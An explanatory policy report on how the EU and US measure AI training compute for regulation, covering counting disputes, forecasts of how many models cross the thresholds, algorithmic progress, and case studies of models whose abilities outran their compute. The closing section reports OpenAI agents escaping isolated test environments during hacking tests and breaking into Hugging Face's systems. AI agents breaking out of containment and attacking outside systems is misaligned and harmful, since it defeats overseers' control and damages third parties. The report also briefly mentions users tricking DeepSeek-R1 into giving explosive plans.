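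The argument for counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student is that part of the student's ability exists only because of the teacher's larger training run. The Commission's general rule that computation contributing to capabilities should count supports this. The Commission also counts the compute behind each model in a merge, so a developer that copies a teacher's weights takes on the teacher's compute, while one that trains a student on the teacher's text outputs does not.

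A rule that student models inherit their teacher's compute would be hard to apply. One teacher can have hundreds of students, and the full 10^26 operations would count toward each of them, even one that had learned only to summarize emails. Many companies train on web text that includes chatbot answers, often without knowing which model wrote them or how much compute that model used. A law could count only part of the teacher's compute toward each student, but there is no accepted way to measure how much ability the student gained from the teacher.

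The exclusion leaves a loophole for a developer that trains a very large model, never sells it and releases only student models distilled from it. The guidelines may close part of this loophole, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product the company provides. It is unclear whether training a student model counts as such a process.

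### Operations at lower precision

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic less exact but faster, and a chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, projects in *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) that 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training may follow.

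The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer switches from 16 bits to 8, the model's total stays the same, but the same chips can reach the 10^25 threshold in about half the time, and so at lower cost.

A regulator could instead weight each operation by its length in bits, so that an 8-bit operation counted as half of a 16-bit one. The total would follow the cost of the hardware more closely. But if a model trained in 8-bit turned out nearly as capable as one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit, the weighted count would make it look half as advanced, which defeats the purpose of using compute as a proxy for capability. Developers would also have to log the precision of each part of the network at each stage of training, because some 4-bit methods keep parts at higher precision throughout and switch the rest to higher precision near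 the end.

Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. A developer that trained a model partly in integer arithmetic could argue that those operations do not count toward the Act's total.

### Estimating an undisclosed run

For an open model, such as Llama or DeepSeek-V3, an outsider can often do the multiplication in a minute. Closed models are much harder. If analysts learn that a company used 20,000 H100 chips, but have to guess that the run lasted 60 to 120 days at 30 to 50 percent utilization, the total in 16-bit arithmetic could be anywhere from 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If the company may have used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the upper end doubles to 2.1 × 10^26. Reasonable guesses can therefore put the same model on either side of the American threshold.

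Even the numerical precision used in training is often unknown. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many of the models missing this information are recent and high-profile. Erben and colleagues report that, of the companies they had seen release reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

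Even a rough classification leaves many doubtful cases. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be. Published statements can be less accurate than these estimates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes 10^26 as "several orders of magnitude" above current models, but Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had already been trained with more than a third of that amount.

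### How objective the number is

A provider must estimate training compute to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, in its own best judgment, and document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain they are. That margin gives a range of about 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.3 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Neither range includes a threshold. Alder's training, reported at 1.4 × 10^25, could have used anywhere from 9.8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, so it might be just under the European threshold.

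A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack called the 10^23 criterion fairly straightforward for companies to assess. That is true for most models, which are far enough from the threshold that neither the 30 percent margin nor the choice of method matters. The 10^25 threshold is less straightforward because the cumulative total includes synthetic data and the other disputed items. In the distillation example, the compute count changes by a factor of twenty depending on one legal choice, and better measurement would not reduce that difference.

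Defenders of compute thresholds also claim that outsiders can check how much compute a developer reports. Erben and colleagues list this among the main advantages of thresholds and suggest comparing the results of the two counting methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. But a cloud company that knows how much compute a customer used can't easily tell whether the chips were training the model, testing it or running a failed experiment, and the Commission's guidelines treat these uses differently. Excluding some uses can make the total a better guide to capability, but it also makes the total harder to verify from outside.

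SB 53 gives more weight to verification. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions, it must aim for tests that are simple to apply and that people other than the developer can verify. A count of all the computation a company rented would meet that aim better than the European total does, but it would include a lot of computation that never went into the model.

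## Statistics on which models cross the lines and what compute predicts

By mid-2025, 33 publicly known models had probably reached the European threshold of 10^25 training operations, according to Epoch AI's list. Epoch's researchers thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. The list has no estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the current total is almost certainly higher.

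### Which models exceed the thresholds

Epoch's researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware for such large runs, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. To find other candidates, they searched benchmark results for models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring models known to exceed the threshold. They didn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately. They sorted their estimates into three levels of confidence.

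| Confidence | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), OpenAI's o3 (no figure) |

Without the speculative entries, the count would be 23. With all the doubtful models added, it would be 55.

For several closed models, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 line. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama-3-70B, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Estimates from different groups vary by similar amounts. *Data-Centric AI Governance* put Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, about three times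 Epoch's figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Only two models on the list have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is well above it. Claude Opus 4 may be below it, because Epoch's plausible range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. xAI's next model, Grok 4, isn't on the list, but Epoch has estimated it at about 5 × 10^26. Eight of the speculative entries, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, and some could also exceed 10^26.

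The 33 models in the regulated group come from 12 developers, which is close to the roughly ten companies that received the Commission's safety questions in August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

### How fast the frontier moves

Epoch's estimate of training compute for Grok 3 is about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 23 months earlier. That is a fivefold increase a year. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so at this rate the frontier passes from the European threshold to the American one in ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

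Most of this growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the long-run trend at 4.6-fold a year and attributes it to three factors. Each year, spending on the largest computing cluster roughly triples, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold, and the longest training runs get about 13 percent longer. Together these multiply to 4.4-fold, close to the trend. To sustain the trend until 2030, a company would need a cluster costing about $200 billion. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would take about six years to produce a tenfold increase.

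Growth in training compute may already have slowed. Grok 4, released only five months after Grok 3, used barely more compute on Epoch AI's figures. Epoch's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But a few months of flat estimates, mostly for companies that publish little, can't show whether the trend has ended.

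### Forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by 2028. They started with 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that are widely cited, expensive, heavily used, historically important or the best at some task.

They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern, in which the largest models use most of it. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90 percent of all training compute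 in the database. Finally, they added simulated models to each size range until its share of the compute was used up, and repeated the process 1,000 times with different assumptions.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
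| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Under the median forecasts, about 32 new models would pass the European threshold in 2026 and about 48 in 2028. To examine each new model with the same care, the AI Office would need about 50% more staff in 2028 than in 2026.

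Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every observed number fell within their 90 percent range. This is a weak test, because their assumptions came from data that included those years. Their result for 2024 is more persuasive. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had already set the size of the year's largest model to match the database.

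Epoch's own forecast, from May 2025, starts with investment. Epoch predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but 80 by 2028, compared with their 47. By 2030 it predicts more than 200. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and only one or two companies stay at the frontier, and 528 if AI turns out to be very profitable for many companies. Both teams used the same database, so the early agreement between the forecasts is only modest support for either.

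Both forecasts probably undercount smaller models. Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to exceed 10^23, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Forecasts for the Commission's 10^23 indicator could therefore be too low by a factor of four, while those for 10^25 and above should miss fewer models.

The totals also differ from the number of models a law would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that developers may never offer some models in Europe, and that the rules can apply to companies that modify a model. They add that such rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, which would make the forecasts too high.

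### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A regulator could keep the number of covered models manageable by tying the threshold to the largest existing model. Kumar and Manning suggest announcing a figure at the start of each quarter and applying it to models trained that quarter. If the figure were a tenth of the largest model's compute, the median forecast is that about 15 new models a year would qualify, with little change between 2025 and 2028. Developers could look up the threshold before they started training, which solves one problem with Hooker's proposal to regulate a fixed share of each year's models. However, a company planning a run a year ahead would still have to guess the threshold.

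Although the median is steady, the actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest ranged from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023. The number also depends on how many companies can afford to compete. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 such models to 56.

One unusually large model can abruptly change a relative threshold. Before Grok 3, the highest estimate on Epoch's list was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest model would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates at 3.4 × 10^25. The updated threshold would have exempted Claude, even though the two models scored in the same range on a widely used benchmark index.

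A relative threshold also rises as fast as the frontier. With fivefold annual growth, it would be 125 times higher after three years. Like the European definition of high-impact capabilities, it could therefore exempt older models that are still dangerous. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier. Researchers can use both, as Epoch AI does in *Data on AI Models*, which defines "large-scale" models by a fixed line of 10^23 and "frontier" models as the top ten by compute at release.

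### Less compute for the same capability

As the frontier advances, the compute needed for any given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 takes 10^26 / r^t operations t years later. Published estimates of r include 3, 6 and 16.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 4 × 10^24 | 25 months |
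| 6-fold | about 5 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | about 2 × 10^22 | 10 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a model with that capability could be below the European threshold after about two years. At the fastest rate, it would be below 10^23 within three years and would not even meet the indicator for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which adapts the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. It replaces the number of parameters, N, with an effective number, N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of progress. It adjusts the amount of training data in the same way, so a later model behaves as if it were larger and had trained on more text. The estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only the main training run.

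Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a sixfold improvement by a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the approach that Epoch also uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related the score to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach the same C therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

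The estimate of k is based on only 12 Llama models and varies with which of them are used. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly improvement. With statistical uncertainty included, estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

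The sixteenfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the paper measures the yearly fall in the least compute any model had used to reach that score, between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a 16-fold reduction a year. A weighted average gave the 60-fold figure in the title, but the paper's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

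These results are very noisy. In the full post, the yearly reduction ranges from twofold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. A critic suggested that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had exaggerated the reduction. The author removed both and got the same median, with a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute per answer, which the training total leaves out.

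A comparison of two Alibaba models makes the high figure more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At a constant rate, that is a 40-fold reduction in training compute in a year, although the newer model generated many more tokens in its answers.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure measures how little compute someone needs to reproduce an existing capability, while the two lower estimates are closer to measuring how much improved methods help developers at the frontier. Followers can train on the outputs of leading models and already know that the capability is possible. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. When they tried a method much like MIRI's in an appendix, they got a median of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400,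 and considered it less reliable.

For a compute threshold, the rate of catching up matters more, because a regulator wants to know how soon a model below the line will match a larger model's dangerous capabilities. It makes no difference whether the smaller model's developer invented a better algorithm or copied the larger model's answers. The threefold estimate therefore probably overstates how long a threshold keeps working, even if it is accurate for the main training run.

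*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that agree on an improvement of about three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one source is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is based on the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

The Epoch essay, whose author worked on some of these studies, gives a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It attributes much of the improvement to better data and says new algorithms alone probably could not explain it. It also cites the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argued that the older method wrongly assumes all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine.

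Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments the essay describes, replacing an older kind of neural network with a modern transformer reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at much larger scales, a company with a small budget gains less from new methods than a frontier company. The table's estimate of 2 × 10^22 would then be too low, since it assumes the same rate of improvement at every scale. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so they are poor evidence about runs of 10^25.

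A threshold that tracks the frontier soon differs greatly from one that tracks a fixed level of capability. A regulator that set a threshold of 10^26 in 2023 would have to raise it to about 1.3 × 10^28 by 2026 to keep it equally close to a frontier growing fivefold a year. To keep covering models of the same capability, the regulator would instead have to lower it to 4 × 10^24, even at the slowest rate of improvement. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

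### How closely capability follows compute

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score rises, on average, roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope, k, is 0.168 per unit of natural logarithm, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score if methods stay the same. The American threshold is ten times the European one. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so the step between the thresholds equals a little over a third of the gap between the two models. Better algorithms and data add about 0.3 a year with no extra compute.

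Individual models can be far from this average. The table combines Epoch's compute estimates with the scores from Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.81 |
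| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same estimated compute, but their scores differ by 0.45. With unchanged methods, a developer would need about 15 times as much compute to gain that much. Part of the gap may come from errors in the estimates, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with a large budget for reasoning before each answer. Epoch also inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, so the table is not independent evidence of a correlation between the two.

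Benchmark scores correlate more closely with release date than with training compute. Epoch AI notes in an analysis of benchmark correlations that general capability correlates strongly with both. Newer models usually have more compute and better methods, so a correlation between compute and capability across several years partly reflects the better methods. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models on two benchmarks, where newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The comparison leaves out many of the best models, including o1, because nobody had a usable estimate of their compute.

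Developers also differ in how well they use compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied about 100 public models and found large variations in efficiency between model families. One general scaling law could describe all the families only after they allowed for those differences. A regulator that knows only a model's total compute doesn't know how efficiently the developer used it.

None of these studies compares training compute with tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Their benchmarks lean towards subjects like mathematics and reasoning, and even there a general score can predict a particular skill poorly. Epoch compared its capabilities index with each benchmark in it. The median correlation was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46, so the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that benchmark. Scores on a test of pathogen design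 might follow general capability closely or hardly at all. The data can therefore help a regulator estimate how many models it will have to examine and how capable they will be on average, but a model's training compute is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

The evidence on autonomy is somewhat better. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. The score explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, ten times the training compute would make the horizon about four times longer if methods stayed the same. A model that can finish longer tasks needs less help from people, which is part of the ability to act without human control. But a time horizon measures success at tasks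 people assigned, so two models with the same horizon could behave very differently when an operator tries to stop them.

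## Cases where the number and the danger came apart

Between June 2024 and July 2026, several AI models gained abilities or did damage for reasons that barely affect a count of training operations. Some had learned to reason at length before answering, and others had tools or worked in large groups. Two biological models could design proteins or genomes but were too narrow to fall under the main legal categories.

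### o1 and longer thinking

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long series of intermediate steps called a chain of thought. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behavior. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult high school mathematics exam, rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each problem.

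OpenAI didn't publish o1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell which thresholds it exceeded. But its scores can still be compared across different numbers of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a math exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. It solved 83 percent when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93 percent when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. The rise from 74 to 93 percent required no further training of o1, so the compute counted toward a legal threshold would be the same at either score.

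A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

The gains vary by subject. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics but only 8 in biology. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that extra inference helps most when solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again. Longer thinking is therefore a more obvious concern for hacking than for biological weapons, where a test may take weeks in a laboratory.

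The same paper offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Spending ten times as much compute on each answer improves a model's performance about as much as a fivefold increase in the compute used for pre-training, the main training run. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations that spends 10,000 times the usual compute on each answer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Its training compute would be well below the European threshold, but it would match a model above the American one. The fivefold figure is uncertain, because the studies behind it give a range from about threefold to tenfold. In this example, that range gives anything from 10^26 to 10^28 operations. The rule also stops working when a model can no longer make use of the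 extra compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes adding unusually heavy inference to the training total, and treats a thousandfold excess as equivalent to about 100 times more training. It also suggests that developers won't exploit this loophole widely, because heavy inference makes every answer more expensive. That reasoning works for a product with millions of users, but an attacker with one valuable target might be willing to pay thousands of times the usual price.

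### DeepSeek-R1

The compute behind DeepSeek-R1 is much better documented. DeepSeek released this reasoning model on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 for R1's reinforcement learning. The total is about 3.9 × 10^24, which is 39 percent of the European threshold and about 4 percent of the American one.

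Even that estimate may be too high. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports 147,000 hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips for all the reasoning stages, including an experimental version called R1-Zero. An H800, like an H100, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 5.2 × 10^23 operations, and at 40 percent utilization about 2.1 × 10^23. The earlier estimate would be possible only if DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. By either estimate, R1 is far below both thresholds.

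R1 performed close to the level of a later version of o1. It scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, a math contest, against 79.2 for o1 and 39.2 for DeepSeek-V3. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 2,029, against 2,061 for o1 and 1,134 for V3.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how R1-Zero was trained with rewards only for correct final answers and no human examples of reasoning. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. This stage used 101,000 of the chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^23 operations at 40 percent utilization. DeepSeek raised the score fivefold with about 4 percent more training compute, although the longer answers made the model more expensive to run.

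The thresholds didn't capture R1's performance, but there is little evidence that it was dangerous. Guo and colleagues warn that users can trick R1 into producing harmful material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. Anyone can remove its safeguards with further training, because DeepSeek published the weights. But Guo and colleagues judged its built-in safety comparable to GPT-4o's, and they didn't measure whether the model would help a novice carry out an attack. At its release, R1 couldn't use search engines or other tools, which limited its ability to act without human control.

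A comparison of R1 and o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, supports the case for compute. R1 answered 30 percent of the questions correctly and o1 answered 47 percent. If o1 had more training compute, which seems likely but is unconfirmed, this would fit the idea that less training compute limits a model's factual recall more than its reasoning. A regulator worried mainly about breadth of knowledge would then have less reason to worry about R1 than its mathematics scores suggest.

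The EU could still have covered R1 by designating it as a model with systemic risk. R1 was famous within days, so the Commission wouldn't have needed a notification to find it. An equally capable model that a company used quietly in its own products would have been much harder to spot.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had more chips than the company that made R1, but it probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier numbered generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 operations, ten times the American threshold.

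Epoch attributes the reversal to new reasoning methods. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same amount of post-training.

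OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But experiments take longer on a larger model, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5, but it estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 was probably below the American threshold, which was no longer in force. If OpenAI had made the full saving in Epoch's illustration, GPT-5 would have used about 7 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold. Epoch doesn't claim that OpenAI did so, and most leading models of the period probably used more compute than that.

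GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, scoring 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09 on the capability scale from Ho and colleagues. With unchanged methods, a developer would have needed about 28 times the compute to gain that much. A regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

A threshold that follows the largest training run could have exempted GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released a month earlier, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would have been about 5 × 10^25. A threshold can also err the other way, by covering a model that is large but not unusually capable. Epoch mentions Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

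Epoch cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the drop in training compute with GPT-5. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, which the European count excludes. Epoch also expected the drop to be temporary, citing an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that began at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would quickly raise the total. Almost a year before OpenAI released GPT-6, Epoch predicted that it would require more compute than GPT-4.5.

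The tenfold saving is a rough figure. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model some reasoning models came from, and it didn't have enough data to repeat the analysis for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families.

### Biological sequence models

Unlike these chatbots, ESM3 and Evo 2 are very narrow models. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, generates proteins. It has 98 billion parameters, and its developers used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train it. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, released with partners in February 2025, analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2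 × 10^24 operations.

ESM3 and Evo 2 were each trained with more than ten times the compute of the lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23, but well below the general thresholds. ESM3 appeared while the American order was in force, so its developer probably had to report it. Evo 2 appeared a month after the order was revoked. Neither model belongs to either European tier, because a model that produces only proteins or DNA lacks the generality the law requires.

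Whether such models add real risk is uncertain. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They first trained the models further on related viruses, then used their own expertise to select about 300 designs and test them in a laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses, none of which can infect people. The experiment shows that a narrow model can help specialists create a functioning virus, but not that one would help the non-experts in the American definition, who would struggle with the laboratory work whatever the model gave them.

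Training data may matter more here than compute. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A second model trained on those genomes could have the same parameter count and compute total yet be much more worrying. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it on the missing genomes, which are a tiny amount of data compared with its original training set.

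Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly say that the American threshold worked for ESM3. It was low, applied only to models trained on biological data, and required only a report. European law doesn't cover models like ESM3 because it requires generality, and a lower threshold wouldn't change that. If the European category is a stand-in for AGI, it is right to leave these models out, and another law would have to deal with them.

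### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected partners because of its skill at finding flaws in software. According to Mondaq, the company wanted to limit criminal misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

Anthropic has not said how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview. Epoch estimated that training an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so Mythos Preview was probably above the European threshold and may have been above the old American one.

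*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls Mythos Preview a "step up" from earlier models. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the results, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

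AISI later tested a version of the same model saved later in its development. This newer version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. That is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a new version of an existing model can noticeably change AISI's view of what the best systems can do.

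A compute threshold could have put Mythos Preview on a list of models to test, but could hardly have singled it out. A threshold low enough to include it with confidence would also have covered dozens of other models, probably including Opus 4.6. To separate those two, a regulator would have had to set the threshold between their training compute totals, and would have had no reason to choose that point before testing them. Even a well-placed threshold would soon have failed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. A fixed threshold also couldn't reliably separate two checkpoints of the same model, since the training between them may add very little compute.

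The thresholds did not measure how well the model performed a harmful task. They also missed some of its ability to act without human control, since it could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's tests measured both. In 2026, the American government chose this kind of test when it based the "covered frontier model" category on cyber capabilities.

The tests were also limited because the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. A bank with a competent security team has less to fear from the model than a small company with outdated software.

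### The Hugging Face incident

AISI tested one model at a time in a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills when a large group of agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. The tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's commercial products do.

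OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it hasn't published a compute figure for either. Both were probably above the European threshold, since 33 models had already reached it by mid-2025.

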